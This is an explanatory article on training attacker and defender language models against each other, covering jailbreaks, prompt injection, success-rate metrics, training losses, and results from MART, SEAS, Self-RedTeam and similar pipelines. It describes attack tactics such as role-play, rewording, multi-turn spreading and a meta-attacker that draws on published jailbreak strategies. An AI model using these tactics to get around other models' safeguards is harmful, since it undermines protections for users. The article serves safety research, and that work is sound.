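# Training attacker and defender language models against each other

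## Why train the attacker and the defender together

Adversarial co-training is a family of methods for making language models safer. A developer trains two models against each other. The attacker writes prompts meant to make another model misbehave, and the defender learns to answer those prompts safely while staying useful. A third system, the judge, scores each exchange, and the developer uses the scores to update both models. The approach grew out of two older practices, safety fine-tuning and red teaming, and inherited most of its vocabulary and some awkward measurement problems from them.

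### Attacks and how researchers count them

After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, including text that would help someone commit a crime. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further, on much less data, to decline harmful requests or offer something safe instead, while still helping with everything else. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. The OpenAI paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection as typical methods.

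Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that an AI agent has to read text from strangers when it browses the web or sorts email. A stranger can hide instructions in that text to divert the agent from its user's task to the stranger's own. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. Wallace and colleagues also include a direct form, in which the user's own message tries to override the product developer's instructions.

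Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The practice began in US military simulations of the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). At first, people did this work for language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks for others to study. OpenAI automated the job because human exercises take a long time to design and run and cannot supply the volume or variety of attacks that training needs, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the attacker that Wallace and colleagues built.

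The usual measure of an attacker, or of a defender's weakness, is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden behaviour as scored by a stated judge. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of harmful objectives for which the target produces a harmful response according to the HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned for that decision. A different judge could give a different rate for the same transcripts. The number of attempts matters even more. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) scored one untrained attacker on 26 harmful requests. With one attempt at each, the attacker succeeded on one request (3.8%). With eight attempts at each and both models unchanged, it succeeded at least once on six (23.1%). Some papers count a case as broken if any attempt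 works, while others average over all attempts, so a comparison between papers that ignores this difference is of little use.

A low ASR can also be useless, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. So careful studies also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure it using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from XSTest and WildJailbreak. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a rival safety method that removed nearly all harmful responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method also reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

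### How training changes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to whole responses. The probability that a model with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ is written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Every method below changes these probabilities, and the methods differ mainly in the evidence they need.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person or another model writes a good response $y$ to each prompt $x$, and training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes that response more probable. SFT reliably teaches a general manner of responding, but it needs the right answers in advance, and its loss carries no information about what is wrong with bad ones.

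Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a comparison. For each prompt there are two responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one training started from, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the method keeps the model to the reference. The loss falls when the model favours the winner over the loser more strongly than the reference does. The derivation assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Paulus,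 Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use an online form, in which the current model writes both responses and a judge picks the winner. They prefer comparisons because, on the evidence they cite, language-model judges are better at choosing between two responses than at scoring one response.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses numerical rewards. The model writes a response, the judge returns a reward, and the algorithm makes the tokens of that response more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) traditionally gets the expected reward from a second network trained to predict rewards. PPO also discourages large updates. It tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability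 before the update, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 in Tava's settings, which use the same technique), the objective gives no benefit for moving it further out. Most training recipes add a penalty for drifting from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and does away with the second network. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each is marked against the group:

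$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \eta},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an attacker writes sixteen attacks on one request and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9. If all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. So a lone success gets a very strong push, which helps an attacker find its feet and, as will become clear, also helps it get stuck.

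### One exchange through the loop

Most joint schemes share a basic loop. It starts from a seed prompt, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. Liu and colleagues give as examples a request for a program that deletes government files and a harmless counterpart, a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker then rewrites the seed. It might put a harmful request in a fictional setting so that the intent survives but the wording no longer looks alarming. If the seed is harmless, the attacker tries to make it look suspicious while keeping it harmless.

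The defender sees only the rewrite and responds, and the judge then scores the exchange. In Liu and colleagues' version, the judge labels whether the attack prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Comparing the first label with the seed also catches an attacker that has changed the subject.

If the defender wrote the file-deleting program, the attacker becomes more likely to use that sort of rewriting, and the defender becomes less likely to comply with it. If the defender refused, the attacker becomes less likely to use that sort of rewriting, and the defender becomes more likely to refuse it. On harmless seeds, the attacker is rewarded for provoking a refusal, and the defender for helping. Without these seeds, the defender could win every exchange by refusing, and the training would produce the over-refusal described above.

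In practice, the models are updated on batches of exchanges. Tava's attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 exchanges, before a GRPO update, and the defender gets a small DPO update after every second round. Other designs update both sides at once, or train one side for a long phase while the other stays fixed (round-based training). Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the two roles, while Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses one model for both.

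### What happens when one side stands still

A developer can train either model alone. In static training, the ordinary method, the defender learns from a fixed set of attacks. In automated red teaming, the attacker learns to attack a fixed target. Both are cheaper and simpler than joint training, so the argument for joint training rests on how each of them fails.

Wallace and colleagues describe models that quickly fit the patterns in a fixed set of attacks but remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts, and Paulus and colleagues make the same criticism of fixed preference data. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only as a defender, against static attack data. It soon reached near-perfect harmlessness in training, but it still responded harmfully to 51.4% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, which disguise harmful requests. The rate before training was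 74.2%, so the model improved, but by much less than its training curve suggested.

An attacker trained against a fixed chatbot can learn to repeat one successful attack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, was among the first to train one language model to attack another. The target was a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, the attacker was another copy of Gopher, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. When the attacker was only prompted to write questions, its half a million questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply.

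Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and included a KL penalty to keep the attacker near its starting point. The 40% came from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those of paid human adversaries, but they drew fewer offensive replies. The reward did not favor novelty and the chatbot never changed, so the same question kept working.

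Later attackers trained against fixed targets behave much the same way. Liu and colleagues classified one such attacker's output using a taxonomy of 35 tactics and found that 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the model they had trained on, and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. A narrow attacker also limits the defender, which can only learn to resist the failures it is shown. Updating both models is appealing because once the defender learns to handle the attacker's usual tactic, that tactic stops earning reward and the attacker has to try others.

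The reasoning makes the benefit of joint training sound more certain than it is. Tava compared an attacker trained against a frozen defender with one trained against a learning defender. It measured variety by how far apart in meaning an attacker's attempts on the same request were, as a fraction of the spread before training. After twelve attacker updates, variety was 0.496 against the frozen defender and 0.891 against the learning one. After twenty-four, it was 0.519 and 0.552. This suggests that a learning defender delays the loss of variety but does little to prevent it. Even the delay is uncertain, because there was only one run of each kind and the two had already diverged before the first defender update, so luck may explain some of the gap.

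### Worst cases, and the question they raise

The idea of training against an opponent predates chatbots. In adversarial training for image classifiers, an inner step searches for the small change to a picture that most confuses the model, and an outer step adjusts the model to classify the altered picture correctly. The method is called min-max optimisation because the model minimises its loss on inputs chosen to maximise it. Paulus and colleagues explicitly place joint training of language models in this tradition. Rewritten prompts replace the altered pictures, and a trained attacker searches for them because nobody can search all possible wordings. In Liu and colleagues' version, a judge scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the expected score while the attacker tries to lower it. This is a zero-sum game, since each player's gain is exactly the other's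 loss. The zero-sum structure lets them prove a safety guarantee at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

The weakest part of joint training is the inner search, in which the attacker looks for prompts that defeat the defender. An attacker updated on its successes produces prompts like those that have already worked, and these may be much weaker than the worst prompt anyone could write. The defender becomes robust to roughly the attacks that the attacker found, plus any others it generalises to.

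A successful run can be explained in two ways. The defender may have learned something general about hostile prompts, so that each new attacker gains less than the last. Or it may resist only the attacker's current strategy, and the two models may keep moving from one exploit to the next. The training curves look similar in both cases. Wallace and colleagues plot an attack success rate that falls when the defender patches a strategy and rises when the attacker finds another. They regard this as healthy, but the same pattern would appear if the defender were adapting only to the current attack. Their better evidence for general learning is that the defender's score on held-out tests climbed fairly steadily through the run, and faster than when the attackers were frozen.

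Other results are harder to interpret. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together for AI agents, the final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original defender and 49.82% against the final one. The defender had clearly improved, but about half the attacks still succeeded. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but GPT-Red also wrote attacks for that model's training, so the figure mainly measures resistance to an attacker the model had trained against. OpenAI has elsewhere called prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on for years.

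## Training in alternating rounds

The simplest way to train an attacker and a defender against each other is in rounds. In each round, the developer collects exchanges between the two models without updating either, then trains on those exchanges. The next round starts with the updated models. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential pipeline of this kind, and three of the four later pipelines described below use it as a baseline.

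### How MART works

In MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), the attacker and defender both started as the same model, Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Ge and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow instructions using just under 4,000 ordinary questions and answers. It had no specific safety training.

They also wrote about 2,400 seed prompts, without answers, and kept about 1,700 for training. These seeds were already attacks, unlike the plain requests that many schemes start from, and each was labeled by topic and style. The attacker warmed up by imitation, learning to write another seed with the same topic and style as the one it was given. Unlike a rewriting attacker, it didn't have to preserve a particular request, only to write a similar prompt that might also work.

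In each round, the attacker receives the attacks that succeeded last time and writes new ones like them. The defender answers. Two reward models from the Llama 2 project act as judges and give each exchange a safety score $s^s$ and a helpfulness score $s^h$. A simple rule then sorts the exchanges:

$$\begin{aligned} s^s<\theta_{\text{adv}} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{the attack joins the attacker's training set}\\ s^s>0.8 \ \text{and}\ s^h>0.4 &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer joins the defender's training set} \end{aligned}$$

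Here $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ is the score below which an answer counts as a successful attack. Exchanges that meet neither condition drop out.

The helpfulness condition guards against over-refusal. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, the defender flatly refused to write an insulting tweet. The answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out of the training set. In another, the defender warned that skipping taxes is illegal and then listed lawful ways to pay less. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness and was included. Ge and colleagues chose the two cut-offs by trial and error, and the results changed little across the range they tried.

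Both models then train by supervised fine-tuning. The attacker learns to produce each successful new attack from the older attack that inspired it, and the defender learns to repeat its own best answers. Neither model learns from its failures, because the rule discards them. The defender may produce few good answers. Ge and colleagues got more of them in the first round by putting a safety instruction in front of the prompts, and in the last round by sampling several answers to each prompt and keeping one that passed.

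The next round starts with both updated models, and the attacker uses the successful attacks as starting points for new ones. Because both models train on the same batch, the attacker at the start of round three has trained against the defender from round two, which training has just updated. This lag is a recurring problem in round-based training.

### Violations round by round

Ge and colleagues tested the defender on SafeEval, a set of 752 held-out prompts similar to the seed prompts, and on 2,312 prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset. They also tracked how often the current attacker's prompts got a bad answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that the safety reward model scored below 0.5.

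| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.38 | 15.43 | 10.11 | 5.85 | 4.79 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.73 | 15.05 | 9.99 | 7.31 | 6.92 |
| Current attacker's prompts | – | 29.74 | 31.89 | 20.33 | 10.21 |

The headline result, a fall in violations of up to 84.7%, comes from SafeEval. The judge there is the same reward model that picked the defender's training answers, so the defender may have learned to produce answers that this model scores highly. Ge and colleagues shared this concern and also used human raters, who found that violations on SafeEval fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of 53.7%.

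The reward model was harsher than the human raters before training and more lenient afterwards. The defender may have learned to exploit the reward model, or the reward model may just be lenient towards well-behaved models. The raters also flagged about twice as many answers as the reward model did for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat, none of which trained in MART.

These are 2023 results on models of that time. The starting model was easy to improve, and the finished defender still did worse than the three chatbots in the comparison, which had human-judged violation rates between 4.2% and 5.7% and have all long since been superseded.

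The defender lost little helpfulness. On 480 everyday questions, the reward model scored the round-four defender 3–4% lower than the round-one defender, and on the public AlpacaEval set the score barely changed. Neither set is designed to include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so these scores are little evidence about over-refusal.

The last row of the table shows that the attacker did slightly better in round two than in round one, even though the defender had improved on both fixed tests, so the attacker was still finding new weaknesses. Its success rate then fell to 20% and then to 10%. Ge and colleagues stopped there because too few attacks succeeded to provide enough data for another round. They suggested using people or other attack methods to go further. The selection rule makes this outcome likely, because the attacker learns only from its successful attacks, and it has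 few of those once the defender resists most of them.

### Getting more out of each round

*DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) keeps MART's basic loop but selects its training data more strictly and uses much smaller models, two copies of Llama-2-7B. The attacker learned to rewrite existing prompts from 960 example pairs, and it had 225,263 prompts to work on. A rewrite enters the attacker's training set only if it succeeds and shares few words and phrases with the attacks already there, as measured by BLEU, a score developed for machine translation.

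The defender answers each attack several times. If exactly one answer is both safe and helpful, it is added to the defender's training set. This selects attacks that the defender can barely resist and skips those it always or never resists. Each round's new data is added to a replay pool of data from earlier rounds, and training stops when the defender's helpfulness starts to drop.

Human raters found violations in 34.3% of the starting model's answers to Anthropic Harmless prompts and in 16% of the final model's. Jiang and colleagues also rebuilt MART at the same scale, and that version reached 20%. The final model and the rebuilt MART differ in several ways, so the four-point gap can't be attributed to any one change. These figures also can't be compared with Ge and colleagues', because the human raters and reward models disagreed in opposite directions. On this dataset, Jiang and colleagues'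 raters flagged far more of the starting model's answers than their reward model did (34.3% against 18.9%), while Ge and colleagues' raters flagged far fewer (12.1% against 26.7%).

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the failures that MART discards. Its attacker and defender both start from Llama-3-8B. The attacker first trains on 16,000 labelled attack prompts, and the defender on about 101,000 general examples with no extra safety training. In each round, the attacker writes five attacks for each of 5,000 seed prompts, and the defender answers each attack five times. The classifier Llama Guard 2 then judges all 125,000 exchanges.

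Diao and colleagues then train both models with DPO. The attacker trains on about 4,800 pairs a round, each made up of a successful attack and a failed one from the same seed. The defender trains on 2,000 pairs, each made up of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack. To keep the defender useful, they add 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each later round.

The attack success rate against the defender on the paper's own test set fell from 62.20% to 21.35%, 10.95% and 7.00% over three rounds. With the MART-style baseline, it rose to 67.90% in the first round and then fell to 32.85%. That baseline appears to be the paper's own pipeline with supervised fine-tuning in place of DPO, since the scores for the two are identical. MART itself halved violations in one round with supervised fine-tuning, so the single training pass here may have been too short, and the comparison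 probably overstates DPO's advantage. Encouragingly, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed roughly level, and refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of attacks fell.

### Longer conversations and a stronger attacker

All three pipelines train on single prompts, but an attacker can also spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains for that case. Its attacker, a fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, writes out some reasoning before each question and has up to five turns.

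The difficulty is deciding which of the defender's replies to blame when a conversation goes wrong. At a given turn, Guo and colleagues take two alternative replies, $r$ and $r'$, continue the conversation from each, and score only how the two conversations end. The defender then minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(r\mid s)}{\pi_t(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_t(r'\mid s)}\right]-\big[R(s_{\text{end}})-R(s'_{\text{end}})\big]\right)^2 ,$$

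where $s$ is the conversation so far, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ are the defender before and after the update, $R$ is the judge's score for a finished conversation, and $\eta$ sets how far a difference in scores can move the model. The loss is zero when the shift in favour of $r$ over $r'$ matches the gap between the two endings. So a polite early reply loses probability if it tends to lead somewhere harmful. This costs about a fifth more tokens than training on the last turn alone.

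Guo and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 600 attack targets and 1,000 harmless prompts. The final attacker succeeded 74.5% of the time against the original Zephyr defender, and 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% of the time against the defenders from successive rounds. It succeeded 48.5% of the time against a defender trained with MART, but MART trains on single prompts, so this comparison favours MTSA. Results on two other multi-turn attacks that weren't used in training are better evidence. The success rate of one fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of the other from 57.5% to 19.5%. The evidence on over-refusal is inconsistent, because the XSTest score improves in their results table but they report a 5.62% rise in refusals in the text.

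Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) focused more on the attacker in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. They had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten published jailbreak papers and gave these to a "meta-attacker", a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The meta-attacker studies its failed attempts, proposes a revised or new strategy, and tries again. It also trains on its successful attempts twice during its phase. The choice of attacker matters a great deal, since an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model in the same role reached an attack success rate of only 8% after one round.

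In alternating training, the attacker improves while the defender stays frozen, and then the defender learns to refuse the successful attacks while the attacker stays frozen. Wang and colleagues retrain the defender from its original checkpoint each time to limit forgetting.

The defender was a model called RR, which another safety method had already hardened. Each stage was tested on 100 new harmful goals, and a goal counted as broken if any of eight attempts worked. The attack success rate rose from 55% to 73% in the attacker's first phase and fell to 4% after the defender's update. A second attacker phase raised it only to 9%, and a second defender update cut it to 7%. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of successful attacks in the first round and under 5% in the second, when neutral technical wording and hypothetical questions largely replaced them.

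The defender became nearly immune to the meta-attacker, which succeeded only 4% of the time, but remained vulnerable to an attack it had not trained against. The Simple Adaptive Attack, a published method that was not among the ten papers, succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, as scored by a rule-based judge. It still succeeded 96% of the time after the first round and 38% after the second. Another hardened model, LAT, resisted this attack completely without any of this training.

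The defender's average score on general benchmarks barely changed (56.20 to 56.32), but its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 75.44% to 68.46%. A gain on one of the coding tests offset part of this drop.

### What rounds buy and what they cost

The main practical benefit of rounds is that each phase is ordinary training on a fixed dataset. The opponent does not change during the update, so the reward for a given kind of attack or answer stays the same. Developers can read the attacks before training on them, chart the strategies as Wang and colleagues did, and discard a bad round.

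Rounds also leave behind a saved pair of models at every stage, which makes cross-play possible. Diao and colleagues tested every attacker in SEAS against every defender. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Defender after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.89 | 16.44 | 6.33 | 3.12 |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.21 | 59.02 | 14.55 | 7.08 |
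| Attacker after round 2 | 91.28 | 90.55 | 51.47 | 24.92 |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.17 | 97.06 | 92.93 | 73.97 |

Diao and colleagues point out that each attacker does worse against later defenders, which is real progress. But when each defender faced the attacker from its own round, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 54.89% at the start to 73.97% at the end. The final defender's ASR was only 7.00% on the fixed test set, so a developer who looked only at that test would greatly overestimate how well the defender holds up against an attacker that has kept adapting.

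The table also shows the drawback of training against an outdated opponent. In SEAS, as in MART, both models train on the same batch, so each new attacker has learned to beat the previous defender. The final attacker succeeded 92.93% of the time against the defender it had trained on, but 73.97% against the next defender. In the previous round, the success rate fell further, from 90.55% to 51.47%. The defender has the same problem because it trains only on the previous attacker's prompts. That is why the final defender holds the round-two attacker to 24.92% but does much worse against the final attacker.

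The attacker does not always stay ahead. Diao and colleagues repeated the run with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the newest attacker's success rate against the newest defender fell from 32.89% to 25.86%, 6.11% and 1.11%. They present this as consistent with the Llama run. Later defenders do improve in both runs, but only the Llama attacker stayed ahead of the newest defender. The Qwen attacker may have been too weak. Even after three rounds, it beat the original defender only 57% of the time, compared with 95% for the Llama attacker.

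### How long a phase should last

A developer can adjust this balance by changing how many updates each model gets before the other is trained. A long attacker phase allows a more thorough search for the current defender's weaknesses, but it also gives the attacker more time to specialise in that defender, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did when it settled on questions about being invisible. A short phase keeps the opponent more up to date, but the attacker may not find much before the defender changes, and there are fewer exchanges to inspect each time. Online self-play, such as Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, takes short phases to the extreme, with every update changing the opponent.

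There is little direct evidence on the right phase length. The closest comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested their attackers halfway through the first phase and again at the end. For the main attacker, the first half raised ASR against the defender from 55% to 73%, and the second half added nothing. They ran six such phases, with attackers of three sizes and two ways of choosing training data. In three of the six, the second half raised ASR against the defender but lowered it against LAT, which the attacker never trained on. This could be a sign of specialisation, but the changes were between 1 and 7 points on about 100 goals, so chance could explain them.

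Long defender phases have a different problem, which is that they can leave the attacker with nothing to learn from. Suppose an attacker gets five independent tries at each seed prompt, and each succeeds with probability $p$. A DPO pair needs at least one success and one failure, so a seed yields a pair with probability

$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5 .$$

At a success rate of 55%, about where SEAS began, 93% of seeds yield a pair. The share would fall to 41% at a success rate of 10%, where MART stopped, and to about 5% at 1%, where the Qwen run ended. At 1%, the attacker would need many more exchanges to learn anything.

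Training the defender in several short phases may work better than one long phase, even with the same data. Diao and colleagues pooled the training data from all three rounds and trained the original defender on it in a single phase. This defender had an ASR of 26.75% on their test set, compared with 7.00% for the defender trained in three stages, and it also scored lower on general ability. One likely reason is that the later data contain answers written by improved defenders, which the original model would rarely produce, so comparing those answers teaches it less about its own mistakes. The experiment varies only how the defender uses the data, since the attacks came from the full three-round run in both cases.

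Wang and colleagues end the attacker's phase when the attacker has succeeded on 95% of its training goals or has gone through five cycles of attempts. Against the strengthened defender, the attacker stayed far below 95%, so the second phase almost certainly ended at the five-cycle limit, which they chose for convenience.

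## One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues train one model to write an attack and then answer it. The model learns from both texts in the same update, so neither role falls more than a step behind the other. Liu and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with results for five Llama and Qwen models.

Using one model mainly saves computing resources. Two models would need twice the memory, or the software would have to keep moving them on and off the GPUs. Liu and colleagues also wanted to see how far a model could improve by finding its own blind spots, with no outside help except a judge. The finished defender is also a trained attacker, though, which anyone releasing it has to consider.

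### From seed to verdict

At the start of each step, the training software freezes a copy of the model, and that copy writes all the text for the step. The seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless, come from WildJailbreak's training data. Liu and colleagues instruct the attacker to turn each seed into a more elaborate prompt that stays on topic and that a safety classifier would label the same way as the seed.

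The attacker writes its reasoning in one section and then the finished prompt in another, and the software passes only the prompt to the defender. The defender also reasons privately before replying, and the judge receives neither side's reasoning. The starting models had not learned this format, so both roles earn a small reward for following it.

In the one example Liu and colleagues give, the seed was a vague request about exploiting vulnerable people. The attacker planned in its reasoning to tie this to a specific context, then wrote a request for a fraud aimed at people who had recently lost their jobs. This request was more specific than the seed but hardly better disguised. The defender identified the signs of a scam in its reasoning, and its reply warned readers about such offers.

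The judge is a classifier called WildGuard-7B. Besides the zero-sum reward, the attacker earns a little extra for keeping the seed's intent.

### One update for both roles

Each attack or reply ends up with a total reward $R_P$, where $P$ is the role. The software turns this into an advantage for each token $t$:

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(i)$ measures how far the model's prediction at token $i$ has drifted from the starting model's, $T$ is the last token, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The sum runs from the current token to the end, so the penalty at each token includes its own drift and any drift that follows. The penalty works slightly against the safety training, because the starting model complied with harmful requests.

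Self-RedTeam then rescales the advantages separately for each role:

$$\hat A_{P,t}=\frac{A_{P,t}-\operatorname{mean}(A_P)}{\operatorname{std}(A_P)+\eta}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only the outputs of role $P$ in the batch, and $\eta$ is again a tiny constant. The underlying algorithm, from *REINFORCE++* (2025), is a simplified relative of PPO without the second network. By default it rescales over the whole batch, but Liu and colleagues found that rescaling each role separately was particularly important for good performance.

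Suppose the defender wins 90 of 100 exchanges, and the reward is 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The 200 pooled rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so rescaling them together changes nothing. Every successful defence gets +1 and every failed attack gets −1, however common those outcomes are. With separate rescaling, the attacker's ten successes get +3 each and its ninety failures about −0.33, while the defender's ten failures get −3 each and its ninety successes about +0.33. The rare outcomes, which carry the most information, now produce the strongest updates. Over very many samples the two approaches would update the model in the same direction, but in a batch of ordinary size the pooled version is much noisier.

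Other work on shared models has run into the same problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained one model to play both sides of games such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. They kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from the actual reward. Without this correction, the models began writing empty reasoning sections after 200 steps. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that the model learns nothing from the game in the extreme case where a single output is scored in both roles and both scores enter the same group, because the rewards $r$ and $-r$ cancel exactly. Self-RedTeam avoids this case even without separate rescaling, since its attacker and defender write different texts. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model in both roles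 and balances the attacker's objective against the defender's with an adjustable weight.

With the rescaled advantages in hand, the model minimises

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L(\theta)=&-\hat{\mathbb E}_{P,t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{P,t}\hat A_{P,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{P,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{P,t}\big)\Big]\\&-c\,\hat{\mathbb E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].\end{aligned}$$

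The first line is PPO's clipped objective, where $\rho_{P,t}$ is the ratio of new to old probability and $\epsilon$ sets the clipping range. The average runs over tokens from both roles, so each update trains the model to both attack and defend.

The second line is an ordinary SFT loss with weight $c$. Liu and colleagues added it because models trained on the game alone were safe but poor at conversation. The judge checks only for harm and refusal, so a terse, dull answer passes. The starting model wrote the 30,000 SFT examples. It answered 15,000 harmless WildJailbreak prompts and 15,000 general chat prompts, and then, in a separate session, wrote reasoning that could have led to each answer. Classifiers removed the few harmful answers and mistaken refusals. This term trains the model to keep answering ordinary questions as it did before, but in the new format.

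### Data, scale and cost

Half of the 26,000 prompts in the reinforcement-learning data are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each group before they go to the defender, and the rest go unchanged. This gives the defender practice on plain requests as well as disguised ones.

Liu and colleagues planned the learning-rate schedule for 300 steps but stopped each run at 200. Each step used 128 training examples, so a run covered less than one full pass over the data. Runs took two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs.

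Without the SFT term, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, against 1 hour 51 minutes for static training. On Qwen2.5-7B, it took 2 hours 14 minutes against 1 hour 33 minutes. This 44% to 48% increase roughly matches the extra data. The defender answers 26,000 prompts under either method, but under self-play the model also learns from the 13,000 attacks it writes. With SFT, self-play took 15% longer than static training on Qwen and about the same time on Llama. Both methods need the same amount of GPU memory.

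### What each ingredient adds

Static training cut the ASR of Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, from 74.2% to 51.4% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. Adding SFT to static training made little difference (50.5%), while self-play with SFT lowered the ASR to 37.2%.

Results for two smaller models show the separate effects more fully. In the table below, "ASR" is the percentage of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts that drew a harmful response. "Answered" is the percentage of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts that the model answered. "Chat" is the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often another model rates the tested model's answers above GPT-4o's.

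| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Answered | Chat | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Answered | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 99.2 | 33.4 | 67.5 | 98.4 | 24.7 |
| Static | 59.4 | 98.5 | 22.9 | 34.5 | 95.2 | 21.9 |
| Static + SFT | 56.6 | 99.2 | 35.6 | 25.9 | 94.1 | 22.6 |
| Self-play | 31.8 | 94.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 | 85.2 | 17.7 |
| Self-play + SFT | 48.9 | 97.9 | 34.9 | 21.4 | 93.6 | 21.4 |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning or SFT | 37.3 | 95.2 | 31.7 | 2.4 | 52.8 | 23.3 |

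Self-play gives a lower attack success rate (ASR) than static training in every like-for-like comparison, but the gap is much smaller when training includes the SFT term. On Qwen, the gap is 27.6 points without SFT and 7.7 points with it. SFT restores the chat score lost in self-play but makes the model easier to attack. Liu and colleagues recommend the version with SFT, which is a sensible choice for a chatbot, though it is not the safest model they trained.

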